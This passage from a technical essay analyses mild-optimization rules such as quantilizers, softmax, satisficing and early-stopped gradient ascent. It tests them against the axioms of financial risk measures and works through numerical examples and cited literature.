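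Applying the exponential to ranks instead of values does work. With four equally likely options, for example, the rule could make each option e times as likely to be chosen as the one ranked just below it, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Softmax with β = 1 gives the same probabilities for the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the rank-based probabilities don't depend on the gaps between the values. They decrease down the ranking, so the rule is a mixture of quantilizers and satisfies all four axioms.

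Unlike softmax, a quantilizer can change the relative probabilities of two options when other options are removed. With q = 1/2, it is equally likely to return the 2 and the 3 from the options 0, 1, 2 and 3, but it always returns the 3 if only the 2 and the 3 are available. Pitis shows that with three or more options, softmax follows from two requirements. Better options must be more likely, and the ratio between the probabilities of two options must depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available. From option a to b to c, the ratios multiply while the differences add, so the ratio must be an exponential function of the difference.

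Anyone who insists on this independence from other options must therefore give up the scale axiom, since every softmax with a positive β breaks it. The independence is useful when developers often add or remove options, but Pitis notes that near-duplicates make it much less attractive. If a language model has eleven equally good answers and ten of them are paraphrases of each other, softmax returns one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time. (A quantilizer would do the same if ν gave all eleven equal probability, so part of the remedy is to choose a better ν.)

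The scale of the objective can also be informative. If ratings are typically wrong by about five points, a difference of one point should count for little and a difference of fifty for a lot. A designer could then sensibly choose β in those units. Pitis argues that no temperature is right or wrong until the scale of the rewards is fixed, because we can infer only the product of β and that scale from choices.

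### An option exactly at the cutoff

Another way to turn a satisficer's threshold into a quantile is to return an option exactly at the cutoff instead of drawing from the options above it. If we read f as a bank's losses, this rule's score is Value at Risk. The rule obeys the shift, scale and monotonicity axioms because the cutoff shifts and scales with the objective and never falls when options improve.

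It still breaks subadditivity, just as returning the second-best of three options did. With ten equally likely options, let f and g each equal 1 at a different option and 0 elsewhere. The second-best option is worth 0 under f and under g, but 1 under f + g.

Value at Risk has the same defect, as the earlier example of a bank with two loans shows. The defect can't occur if two objectives rank the options in the same order, because the same option is second-best every time and the scores add up exactly.

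A quantilizer's score is the average of this rule's scores over all cutoffs from the top down to q. Averaging restores subadditivity because the score then also depends on the values above the cutoff. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 1/5 scores 0.5 on f, 0.5 on g and 1 on f + g.

A rule that breaks subadditivity can still choose well. On the 100 plans, the plan at the one-fifth cutoff is rated 81 and is worth 81, and the second-ranked plan is worth 99, while the quantilizer averages 80.5. But a rule that always picks the plan at one of these ranks puts all its probability on that plan, making it 100 times as likely as under ν. If the falsely rated plan had that rank, the rule would choose it every time.

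### Relaxing the shift axiom

Finance has its own reasons to doubt the shift axiom, so one might hope that its weaker versions fit satisficing. Suppose a bank sets aside capital today for a position that pays out next year. An extra dollar next year is usually worth less than a dollar today, and how much less depends on interest rates that nobody knows in advance. El Karoui and Ravanelli therefore proposed, in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007), that an extra dollar should reduce the required capital by at most a dollar. For an optimizer, this becomes

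Q(f + m) ≤ Q(f) + m for every m ≥ 0.

Satisficing obeys this one-sided axiom, known as cash-subadditivity. When every option gains m points, more options may reach the threshold. The new ones were all worth less than those that already qualified, so returning one of them can't raise the score by more than m. If nothing qualified before, the rule was already returning the best option, so the score can't rise by more than m in that case either.

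Weakening the shift axiom also changes how one should express the benefit of diversification. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Montrucchio argued in 2011 that convexity is then too strong, as *Quasi-Logconvex Measures of Risk* (2022) explains, and that quasi-convexity should replace it:

Q(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ the larger of Q(f) and Q(g), for any t between 0 and 1.

Föllmer and Schied showed that quasiconvexity is equivalent to convexity under the shift axiom. *Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) notes that the two can differ when only the one-sided version of that axiom holds. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes replacing convexity with quasiconvexity as separating the principle of diversification from the assumption that cash is always freely available.

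For selection rules, convexity alone implies the shift axiom. For any constant m, Q(f + m) − m lies between the lowest and highest values of f. If Q is convex, this difference is a convex function of m, and a convex function that is bounded over all real m must be constant. So a selection rule that breaks the shift axiom cannot be convex, though it may be quasi-convex.

Satisficing isn't quasi-convex. The objectives (1, 10) and (−5, 1) each score 1, but their even mixture, (−2, 5.5), scores 5.5. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) mentions recent work on a still broader class of risk measures, which need only be monotone and cash-subadditive. That class excludes satisficing too, because it isn't monotone.

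### Satisficing measures in finance

Finance nevertheless has a theory of satisficing. In *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, Brown and Sim (2009) rate an investment by how well it can be expected to reach a target, and they credit the idea to Simon. They argue that people often find it much easier to name a target than to say how much risk they can tolerate.

*Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking* (Huang, 2018) restates their definition of a satisficing measure. The measure grades an investment's payoff minus the target, on a scale from 0 to either 1 or infinity. An investment that reaches the target in every state gets the highest grade, and one that falls short in every state gets 0. If one payoff is at least as high as another in every state, its grade is never lower. Adding a vanishingly small amount to a payoff can't make its grade jump.

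The probability of reaching the target meets all these conditions. Suppose the target is 3, and two projects each have four equally likely outcomes. Project A yields 1, 4, 6 or 9, and project B yields −20, 4, 4 or 4. Both reach the target with probability 3/4, so they get the same grade, although B can miss it by much more.

Brown and Sim connect such grades to a family of risk measures, one for each level of strictness. The grade is the strictest level at which the investment minus the target is still acceptable without extra capital. If the family consists of Value at Risk at different levels, the grade is the probability of reaching the target. If it consists of expected shortfall, the grade is one minus the smallest share of worst outcomes whose average still reaches the target. For project A, the worst 58% of outcomes average exactly 3, so its grade is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Project B averages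 −2 even over all its outcomes, so its grade is 0.

The acceptability indices of Cherny and Madan have a similar form. *Acceptability maximization* (2020) states that each one corresponds to an increasing family of coherent risk measures. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, extend the representation to investments with several kinds of payoff. They drop the shift axiom but still require a mixture of two investments to be at least as good as the worse one. The grade based on expected shortfall meets this requirement, but the probability of reaching a target does not, for the same reason that Value at Risk is not subadditive.

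Brown and Sim's satisficing measures make the target part of the objective, and the investor then searches for the portfolio with the highest grade, whereas Simon's target tells the decision-maker when to stop looking. *Robust Data-Driven Quasiconcave Optimization* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2025) solves problems of this general type by testing one level after another until it finds the highest attainable one. An agent that maximized such a measure would stop caring about extra money once it was certain to reach the target. If no option made that certain, it would choose an option graded 0.42 over one graded 0.41, even if the difference came from an error in its estimates.

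The same idea can produce a rule that does limit optimization. Given a threshold t, the rule uses the largest fraction q for which the quantilizer scores at least t, and maximizes if no such fraction exists. On options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 with t = 2, this gives q = 3/4. The rule returns each of the top three options with probability 1/3 and scores exactly 2, whereas the ordinary satisficer scores 2.5. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under its cap on the density ratio, so no rule with a lower cap could reach the target.

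This rule scores an objective by its average under ν if that average is at least t. Otherwise, the score is t if some option is worth at least t, and the maximum if none is. The rule is monotone and, like the ordinary satisficer, obeys the one-sided shift axiom. It is also quasi-convex, meaning that if two objectives both score at most c, so does any mixture of them. For c below t, an objective scores at most c exactly when no option is worth more than c, and for c at or above t, exactly when its average is at most c. Mixing two objectives that meet the same one of these conditions gives an objective that also meets it.

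The target still has to be realistic. With a target of 101 on the 100 plans, the rule becomes a full maximizer and always returns the bad plan.

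## Which axioms do gradient methods break?

The other half of Appel's exercise was gradient ascent with infinitesimal steps, where the optimizer follows a smooth path that always heads in the direction f rises fastest. If the optimizer has a fixed starting point and runs until it stops moving, its score obeys the shift and scale axioms and the zero bound, but breaks subadditivity and monotonicity.

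Gradient methods satisfy the first three axioms. Adding a constant to f doesn't change its slopes, so the path stays the same. Multiplying f by a positive number k makes every slope k times as steep, so the optimizer follows the same path k times as fast and ends in the same place. The zero bound holds for every rule that returns an option.

Both failures come from local peaks, as hill-climbing on a row of four positions illustrates. The climb starts at the left end and keeps moving to a higher neighbour until there is none.

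| Objective | Position where the climb ends | Score |
|---|---|---|
| f = (0, 1, 0, 5) | Second | 1 |
| g = (0, 0, 2, 0) | First | 0 |
| f + g = (0, 1, 2, 5) | Fourth | 5 |
| f + g with the second position raised to 3 | Second | 3 |

Subadditivity requires a score of at most 1 on f + g, but the score is 5 because g fills in the dip that stopped the climb on f. Raising the value of f + g at the second position to 3 then creates a local maximum there, because the next position is now lower. The climb stops at that point, so the score falls even though no option got worse. Smooth curves with similar peaks and dips give the same results.

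If f is concave, it has no dips to stop gradient ascent, which therefore finds the maximum. The sum of two concave objectives is also concave, so no violation can occur. Gradient ascent run to convergence therefore holds back only when it gets stuck. If the 100 plans from the first section are arranged in order of their ratings, the climb always ends on the top-rated plan, which is bad. In another order it might stop early, but nobody chose that order to make it safe.

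### Stopping after a fixed time

A time limit is a more deliberate form of restraint, but it also breaks the scale axiom, because the optimizer climbs a steeper objective faster. Take f(x) = ax, starting from x = 0. The optimizer moves at speed a, so at time T it is at x = aT and scores

Q(f) = a²T.

Doubling a quadruples the score, but the axiom allows it only to double. This also breaks subadditivity, because doubling f is the same as adding f to itself.

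Monotonicity now fails even without a trap. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, with T = 1. On f(x) = x, the optimizer reaches x = 1 and scores 1. The objective (1 + x)/2 is at least as high everywhere, but it raises the options near the start the most, so it is only half as steep. The optimizer therefore gets only to x = 1/2 and scores 0.75.

For a linear objective, the stopping point aT is also the value of x that maximizes

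ax − x²/(2T),

as one can check by setting the derivative a − x/T to zero. Stopping at time T therefore gives the same choice as maximizing under a quadratic penalty on the distance from the start, and the penalty gets lighter as T grows. In the example just given, the objective minus the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when the options improve, even though the score falls.

Limiting the optimizer's distance instead of its time restores the scale axiom. If the optimizer stops after a path of fixed length, a steeper objective only gets it to the same place sooner. On linear objectives, this rule obeys all four axioms because it returns the best option within that distance of the start. On other objectives, it can still run into traps. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a softer version that penalizes the square of the path's length, and proves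 that training then follows the same path as ordinary gradient flow but stops earlier. On a linear objective, it stops after a distance proportional to the steepness, just as it would with a time limit, so this version breaks the scale axiom.

### Early stopping and penalties in statistics

Statisticians have studied the link between early stopping and penalties in detail. They minimize a loss, which is the same as maximizing its negative, and the options are the possible parameters of a model. They usually compare early stopping with ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared size of the parameters to the loss.

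*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression on least-squares problems, starting from zero and setting the ridge penalty λ = 1/t, where t is the stopping time. In a direction where the loss has curvature s, early stopping covers a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance to the unpenalized optimum, and ridge covers s/(s + λ).

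| ts | Early stopping | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.833 |

The two nearly agree when the curvature is low, where the loss is almost linear over the distance covered. No choice of λ for a given t makes them agree at every curvature. But the practical difference is modest. Ali and colleagues prove that, for every t, the expected squared error of the stopped estimate is at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

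They also show that the stopped estimate exactly solves a least-squares problem with a different quadratic penalty, whose weight in a direction of curvature s is s/(exp(ts) − 1). With t = 1, that weight is close to 1 in a nearly flat direction, 0.58 at curvature 1 and 0.31 at curvature 2. (*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this prediction as a test case for inferring hidden penalties from training.) So the penalty depends on the objective, whereas a convex risk measure needs one penalty function for all objectives. No fixed penalty can match the stopped estimate on every objective, because the linear objectives already force the penalty to be x²/(2T), up to an added constant. With T = 1 and curvature 1, the solution under that penalty moves half the distance to the minimum, while the stopped estimate moves 63%.

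A looser relation holds for every concave objective whose slope doesn't change too abruptly. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bounds the stopped optimizer's score at time T minus 1/(4T) times the squared distance it has moved. This penalized score is at least the best value attainable with a penalty weight of 1/T, and at most the best attainable with a weight of 1/(4T). *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the solutions themselves. The stopped and penalized solutions point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and their sizes differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

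Those bounds still allow real differences. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that early stopping's error on new data is at most a constant multiple of ridge's, but ridge's error can exceed early stopping's by a factor that grows with the amount of data, even with the best λ. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds an advantage for explicit penalties in linear models with dense signals, where many inputs each contribute something. In that setting, the best explicit penalty is nearly as efficient as possible, while the best stopping time gets close but generally falls short. The two results are compatible because the second gap fits within the constant factor that the first result allows.

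The logistic regression paper also contains a clear example of Goodhart's law, in which the loss on the training data is a proxy for the loss on new data. When a model has more parameters than data points and the labels are noisy, running gradient descent to convergence makes the loss on new data infinite. With a well-chosen stopping time, the loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. In the proof, however, the stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice.

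When the objective is not concave, the climb no longer corresponds to maximizing with a penalty. On (0, 1, 0, 5), the climb stays at the second position however long it runs, but a penalized maximizer moves to the fourth once the penalty is small enough.

The link also depends on how we describe the options. Suppose x is a length in metres and f rises by 1 point per metre. In one unit of time, gradient ascent moves 1 metre. If we measure the same length in centimetres, f rises by 0.01 points per centimetre, so the optimizer moves 0.01 centimetres, which is 10,000 times less. Less trivial changes of description alter the penalty's form as well as its weight. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) trains diagonal linear networks, which are linear models with each coefficient built from products of trainable numbers. In its experiments, the solutions found by stopping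 training closely follow those found by using a penalty that depends on where training started.

### Ascent over distributions

An optimizer can also climb in the space of distributions, starting at the reference distribution ν and adjusting the probabilities to raise the expected value of f. This removes suboptimal local maxima, because expected value is a linear function of the probabilities even when f has many peaks.

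To say which direction is steepest, we need a measure of how large a change in the distribution is. Let v(x) be the rate at which the probability p(x) changes, with the rates adding up to zero. The natural gradient measures the size of a change by the sum of v(x)²/p(x), so adding 0.01 to a probability of 0.02 counts as a bigger change than adding it to 0.5. Among changes of a given size, the one that raises expected f fastest is proportional to

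v(x) = p(x)·(f(x) − E_p[f]).

Options better than the current average gain probability, and those worse than it lose probability. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) notes that biologists call this the replicator equation, where p(x) is the share of a population with trait x and f(x) is the trait's fitness.

The equation is easy to solve. The logarithm of p(x) grows at the rate v(x)/p(x) = f(x) − E_p[f]. For two options x and y, the average cancels, so the logarithm of p(x)/p(y) grows at the constant rate f(x) − f(y). At time T, therefore,

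p(x)/p(y) = (ν(x)/ν(y))·exp(T(f(x) − f(y))).

This is exactly softmax with β = T. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) makes the same connection by writing solutions of the replicator equation as exponential families. So one half of Appel's exercise is a special case of the other, provided the ascent is over distributions and uses the natural gradient.

| Axiom | Over options, to convergence | Over options, to time T | Over distributions, to convergence | Over distributions, to time T |
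|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subadditivity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zero bound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

When run to convergence, ascent over distributions fully maximizes over the options that ν can produce. On (0, 1, 0, 5), where the climb over positions stuck at 1, it starts from the uniform distribution with an expected value of 1.5, reaches 4.86 at T = 1 and approaches 5 as T grows.

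The steps don't have to be small. Paik and colleagues consider exponentiated gradient descent, which in the optimizer's terms multiplies each probability by exp(ηf(x)) at every step and then rescales the total to 1. After T steps the result is exactly softmax at β = ηT, which is also the distribution that maximizes expected f minus 1/β times the KL divergence from ν. Early stopping and a fixed penalty therefore give the same choice for every objective, whereas over options they did so only for linear objectives. The score still breaks the axioms that softmax breaks, because it leaves out the penalty.

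The exact match disappears if the objective is not linear in the probabilities, as when someone averages several forecasts with adjustable weights and judges the averaged forecast. Paik and colleagues then give only a pair of bounds, whose penalty weights differ by a factor of 2d + 2 for d forecasts. In their experiments, the stopped and penalized solutions agree much more closely than these bounds guarantee.

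Ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax model doesn't produce softmax with β = T either. Such a model stores a number called a logit for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the exponential function. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) explains that the natural gradient raises each logit at the rate f(x), while the ordinary gradient changes it at the rate p(x)·(f(x) − E_p[f]). Under ordinary ascent, a good option that starts out rare therefore gains slowly. Suppose two options tie for best and start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Natural-gradient ascent keeps their ratio at 2 to 1, while ordinary ascent widens it. Both methods end up with all the probability on the best options.

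### Do real optimizers nearly obey the axioms?

The reader of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* who asked about approximate axioms expected any reasonable deterministic optimizer to at least "almost" satisfy them. Stanisław Ulam asked a related question in 1940, whether a function that is additive up to a small error must be close to one that is exactly additive. *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it* (2010) gives Donald Hyers's answer that if the error is at most ε, there is exactly one additive function within ε of the original. The earlier argument, which repeatedly doubled f to find a nearby coherent score, adapts Hyers's method.

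Hyers and Ulam also studied functions that are convex up to an error of ε, meaning that

Q(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ tQ(f) + (1 − t)Q(g) + ε for any t between 0 and 1.

Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, found the best possible bound on the distance from an approximately convex function to a convex one. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of dimensions. A score has one dimension per option, so the bound is about 1.8ε with 10 options, 3.4ε with 100 and 10ε with a million.

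For selection rules, this gives an approximate theorem with convexity as its only assumption. Let W be the largest convex function that never exceeds Q. Since Q(f) lies between the lowest and highest values of f, W(f) can't exceed the highest value or fall far below the lowest. The earlier arguments that a convex score must be monotone and obey the shift axiom used only convexity and limits of this kind, so they also apply to W. W is therefore a convex risk measure after the change of sign. Adding a constant to W centres the error. Every selection rule with a nearly convex score therefore scores nearly as well as an optimizer that maximizes expected f minus some fixed penalty, when the penalty is subtracted from the optimizer's score. The earlier theorem's bound didn't depend on the number of options, but that theorem also needed the scale axiom to hold approximately.

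Neither theorem helps with gradient ascent run to convergence. Gradient ascent obeys the scale axiom, so multiplying two objectives by 1,000 also multiplies any violation of subadditivity by 1,000, and no fixed error term can bound the violation. Restricting the ratings to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help much. The climb scores 0.01 on (0, 0.01, 0, 1) and 0 on (0, 0, 0.02, 0), but it scores 1 on their sum, a violation of 0.99, which is nearly the whole range. If two neighbouring positions are almost tied, a rounding error can decide whether the climb continues and change the score by any amount.

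### Random restarts

A common remedy for local peaks is to climb from several random starting points and keep the best result. The table gives the expected scores on the four positions when each start is equally likely and each climb moves to the higher of its neighbours.

| Starts | (0, 1, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | Their sum, (0, 1, 2, 5) | Sum with the trap, (0, 3, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
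| 1 random | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 random | 4 | 1.875 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 random | 4.875 | 1.998 | 5 | 4.94 |

With two random starts, the first two scores add up to more than 5, so this pair no longer violates subadditivity. The trap still lowers the score, though each extra start halves the loss. Because monotonicity fails, subadditivity must fail for some other pair. One such pair is (0, 3, 2, 5) and (0, −2, 0, 0). The second always scores 0, but adding it removes the trap and raises the score from 4.5 to 5.

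Best-of-n also draws n random options and returns the best, but it has none of these problems because its shortlist doesn't depend on the objective f. With restarts, the shortlist is the peaks that the climbs reach, and these move when f changes.

Climbing never lowers a draw's score, so the best of n restarts scores at least as much as best-of-n sampling from the same starting distribution, and at most the maximum. As n grows, these two bounds converge and the violations vanish, but by then the optimizer is a full maximizer and no longer mild. This can take many restarts in a large option set. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to the highest peak, 100 restarts miss it about 90% of the time.

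## Do convex risk measures describe limited optimization better than coherent ones?

Convex risk measures cover more optimization rules than coherent ones do, and the most important addition is softmax. However, they describe softmax's penalized value, V(f), and not its score, which isn't monotone. V(f) is the maximum, over all attainable distributions, of expected f minus a penalty that depends on the distribution.

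### What softmax maximizes

For softmax, the penalty is KL(p, ν)/β, where KL(p, ν) is the KL divergence of the chosen distribution p from the reference distribution ν. To see this, let

V(f) = (1/β)·log E_ν[exp(βf)].

Softmax returns option x with probability s(x) = ν(x)·exp(β(f(x) − V(f))), because V(f) is exactly the constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging under any distribution p gives

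E_p[f] − KL(p, ν)/β = V(f) − KL(p, s)/β.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The left side is therefore at most V(f), and it equals V(f) only for the softmax distribution.

If f is a bank's losses, this V is the entropic risk measure. Föllmer and Weber note that it increases with β, from the average loss as β approaches 0 to the largest possible loss as β grows without bound. When the options are equally likely, V equals mellowmax, so it is convex but breaks the scale axiom. For two equally likely options worth 0 and 1, with β = 1, softmax averages 0.731 and the penalty is 0.111, so V is 0.620.

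The penalty also explains why improving an option can lower softmax's score. In the earlier example, changing (0, 10) to (9, 10) lowers the score by 0.27. But the penalty falls by more, from 0.69 to 0.11, because softmax no longer moves nearly all its probability to one option. The score minus the penalty therefore rises.

Whether V is worth knowing depends on what the penalty represents. If it estimates a real harm, such as the damage that unfamiliar options tend to do, then V estimates the net benefit, and softmax's odd behaviour is sensible. If the penalty is only a way to limit optimization, people receive the true value of the option that the rule returns, not V, and the convex axioms don't directly constrain that value.

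### A price or a budget

Softmax applies a fixed penalty of 1/β points per unit of KL divergence. A designer could instead cap the divergence and let the optimizer maximize expected f over all distributions p with KL(p, ν) ≤ c. These distributions form a fixed convex set, so the score obeys all four coherence axioms.

In finance, this coherent measure is called entropic value-at-risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*. The matching optimizer is still softmax, but its β depends on the objective. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) shows that the best distribution uses the whole budget unless the top-rated options make up at least exp(−c) of ν. In that case, the optimizer can put all its probability on them without exceeding the budget.

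The table compares a price of 1 with a budget of 0.111 on two equally likely options.

| Values | Better option, fixed price | KL used, fixed price | Better option, fixed budget | β, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.731 | 10 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.1 |

An optimizer that is penalized for moving away from ν moves further when there is more to gain, whereas one with a fixed limit on that distance always moves equally far, and β adjusts to cancel any change of scale.

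One formula connects the two. Write V_β for softmax's penalized value at a given β. For any distribution within the budget, E_p[f] ≤ V_β(f) + KL(p, ν)/β ≤ V_β(f) + c/β. Both inequalities become equalities for the softmax distribution that exactly uses up the budget, so the budget score is

Q(f) = min over β of (V_β(f) + c/β).

The name comes from a second meaning of this expression. By Chernoff's inequality, the share of ν worth at least a is at most E_ν[exp(βf)]·exp(−βa). Setting this bound equal to q and solving for a gives V_β(f) + log(1/q)/β. So the budget score with c = log(1/q) is the lowest upper bound that Chernoff's inequality gives for the top-q cutoff, which is the counterpart of Value at Risk.

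The budget score is also at least as high as the score of a quantilizer with fraction q. A quantilizer's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, so its KL divergence never exceeds log(1/q), and its distribution is within the budget. On the 100 plans from the first section, the quantilizer with q = 1/2 scores 75.5, and softmax with a KL budget of log 2 scores 82.0. But softmax makes the plan rated 100 about 5.2 times as likely as it is under ν, while the quantilizer makes it twice as likely. Since that plan's true value is −100, the average true values are almost the same, 71.7 for softmax and 71.5 for the quantilizer.

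The distinction between penalizing divergence from ν and capping it isn't specific to KL divergence. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) studies caps on other measures of how far p is from ν. For the quantilizer, the two approaches are equivalent, because its penalty is zero if no density ratio exceeds 1/q and infinite otherwise, and multiplying either value by a positive weight leaves it unchanged.

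The effect of a limit on KL divergence depends on whether it applies to each choice or to all of them together. Suppose an optimizer makes 100 separate choices between 0 and 1, and the objective is their sum. Under a KL penalty with weight 1, softmax picks 1 with probability 0.731 each time, which gives an expected total of 73.1 and a total KL divergence of 11.1 from random choice. If the total divergence is limited to 0.111, the probability falls to 0.524 and the expected total to 52.4, barely above the 50 that random choice would give. Applying the 0.111 limit to each choice separately brings the expected total back to 73.1.

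Föllmer and Knispel (2011), in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, describe the same effect for an insurer with n independent contracts. With a KL budget, the capital per contract approaches the average loss, and the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a price, the excess never shrinks, because the entropic risk measure of a sum of independent losses is the sum of their separate measures. An insurer wants the excess to shrink, since pooling risks is the point of the business. For a designer it is less clear. A budget limits the total departure from ν however large the job is, but leaves a large job almost unoptimized, while a price treats each part as if it were the only one. Föllmer and Knispel also consider a measure with both a price and a budget, whose excess shrinks at the same rate as with the budget alone. (The question of what counts as one job comes up again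 when the choices follow one another in time.)

### Which rules have a penalty?

The convex framework applies to a rule only if the rule always maximizes the expected value of the objective f minus some fixed penalty. By a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, a rule does this exactly when it is cyclically monotone. This means that if the rule returns a distribution for each objective in any list, reassigning those distributions among the objectives never raises the total expected value.

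A penalized maximizer passes the test. For each objective, its answer has an expected value minus penalty at least as high as any other answer's. If we add these inequalities over the list, each answer's penalty appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the inequality that the test requires.

For the other direction, we can construct V from the rule's answers. Start from the objective that is 0 everywhere and move to f through any chain of intermediate objectives. A step from g to h contributes E_{s(g)}[h − g], the amount by which the rule's answer to g improves when the objective changes to h. Let V(f) be the supremum of the total over all chains. Cyclic monotonicity keeps it finite, because otherwise returning from f to 0 would complete a cycle with a positive total. Adding one more step to a chain gives

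V(g) ≥ V(f) + E_{s(f)}[g − f] for every g.

So V is convex, and the rule's probabilities are the weights of a supporting hyperplane, as in the proof of Appel's theorem. Let the penalty α(p) be the largest value of E_p[g] − V(g) over all objectives g. Then E_p[f] − α(p) is at most V(f) for every p, with equality when p is the rule's distribution for f.

We can also calculate V from scores alone. As t goes from 0 to 1, V(tf) grows at the rate E_{s(tf)}[f], which is Q(tf)/t. If the lightest penalty is zero, then

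V(f) = the integral of Q(tf)/t for t from 0 to 1.

For softmax on the options 0 and 1 with β = 1, this is the integral of exp(t)/(1 + exp(t)), which is 0.620 as before. If a rule obeys the scale axiom, Q(tf)/t always equals Q(f), so V and Q are equal. A quantilizer's score can therefore be a coherent risk measure without a correction for a penalty.

This integral gives a weaker test that requires only the scores. If the resulting V is convex and Q(tf) changes continuously with t, the rule gets exactly the same scores as some penalized maximizer. Its choices may still differ from that maximizer's, just as the imitator matched the quantilizer's scores but made different choices.

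The table shows the full test applied to pairs of objectives. The satisficer searches in order with a threshold of 1, and the hill climb starts at the left end.

| Rule | First objective | Second objective | Total with own answers | Total with answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 10.73 | 8.31 |
| Satisficing | (1, 10) | (0, 1) | 2 | 10 |
| Hill climbing | (0, 1, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 2, 3) | 4 | 6 |

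No penalty of any shape can explain satisficing or hill climbing. When the options are worth (1, 10), the satisficer stops at the first and forgoes a gain of 9, but when they are worth (0, 1), it goes on to the second for a gain of only 1. Hill climbing misses the value of 5 in one objective but finds the value of 3 in the other.

Quantilizers meet a stronger condition than this test: they never gain by reusing their answer to another objective. Softmax fails that condition, because it would score almost 1 on (0, 1), instead of 0.731, if it reused its answer to (0, 10). It still passes the weaker test because using its answer to (0, 1) on (0, 10) would lose more than the first swap gains.

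Applying the test to an objective f and a scaled copy tf shows that, for any penalized maximizer, the expected value of f under s(tf) can't fall as t increases. Scaling up the objective therefore never makes a penalized maximizer optimize less. A satisficer with a fixed threshold does optimize less when all the values grow, because more options meet the threshold, so it isn't a penalized maximizer. Softmax with β set to 10 divided by the gap between the best and worst values isn't one either. It obeys the scale axiom, so if it were a penalized maximizer, its V would equal its score, which isn't monotone.

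### Maximizing with noise

A full maximizer with noisy information also has a penalty, although nobody designed it to limit its optimization. Suppose the optimizer adds a random error to each option's value, with a distribution that doesn't depend on f, and returns the option with the highest total. For any fixed draw of the errors, the optimizer is a maximizer, so reassigning its answers can't raise the total of value plus error. Each answer still appears once after the reassignment, so the errors cancel. Averaging over draws then shows that the rule is cyclically monotone.

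Economists use this model to describe how people choose between products or ways of travelling to work. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, study it through its expected maximum,

W(f) = E[the highest value of f(x) + error(x)].

W is convex because it is an average of maxima. Its slope in the direction of each option is the probability of choosing that option. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve from the study of extremes, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Wider errors correspond to a smaller β.

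In this version, the KL penalty is the amount of favourable error that the optimizer gives up. Suppose there are two options, β = 1 and the Gumbel errors have mean zero. If both options are worth 0, the optimizer picks the one with the higher error, which averages 0.693. If they are worth 0 and 1, the optimizer sometimes picks the better option despite its lower error, so the average error of its choice is only 0.582. The difference, 0.111, is the KL penalty calculated earlier. The errors add nothing to the value of f, so the noisy optimizer's expected maximum overstates the value it gets.

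Not every penalized maximizer is a noisy maximizer. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm that every noisy maximizer satisfying mild technical conditions is also a penalized maximizer, but that with four or more options, no error distribution reproduces the penalty −Σ log p(x). Additive noise can't produce complementary options, because improving one option can only take probability away from the others. Under some penalties, improving one product can also make people more likely to choose another, for instance because they share a brand. Feng and colleagues prove that penalized maximizers become equivalent to noisy ones if the most favourable error distribution can be chosen from a fixed set after seeing f.

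Quantilizers aren't noisy maximizers in general either. If the errors are finite, multiplying f by a large enough number makes them irrelevant, so a noisy maximizer that obeys the scale axiom must be a full maximizer. To avoid this, some errors must be minus infinity, which removes options from consideration at random. The rule then maximizes over a random shortlist, as best-of-n does, but the earlier example of four options showed that no random shortlist reproduces the quantilizer with q = 1/2.

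### What singles out a penalty?

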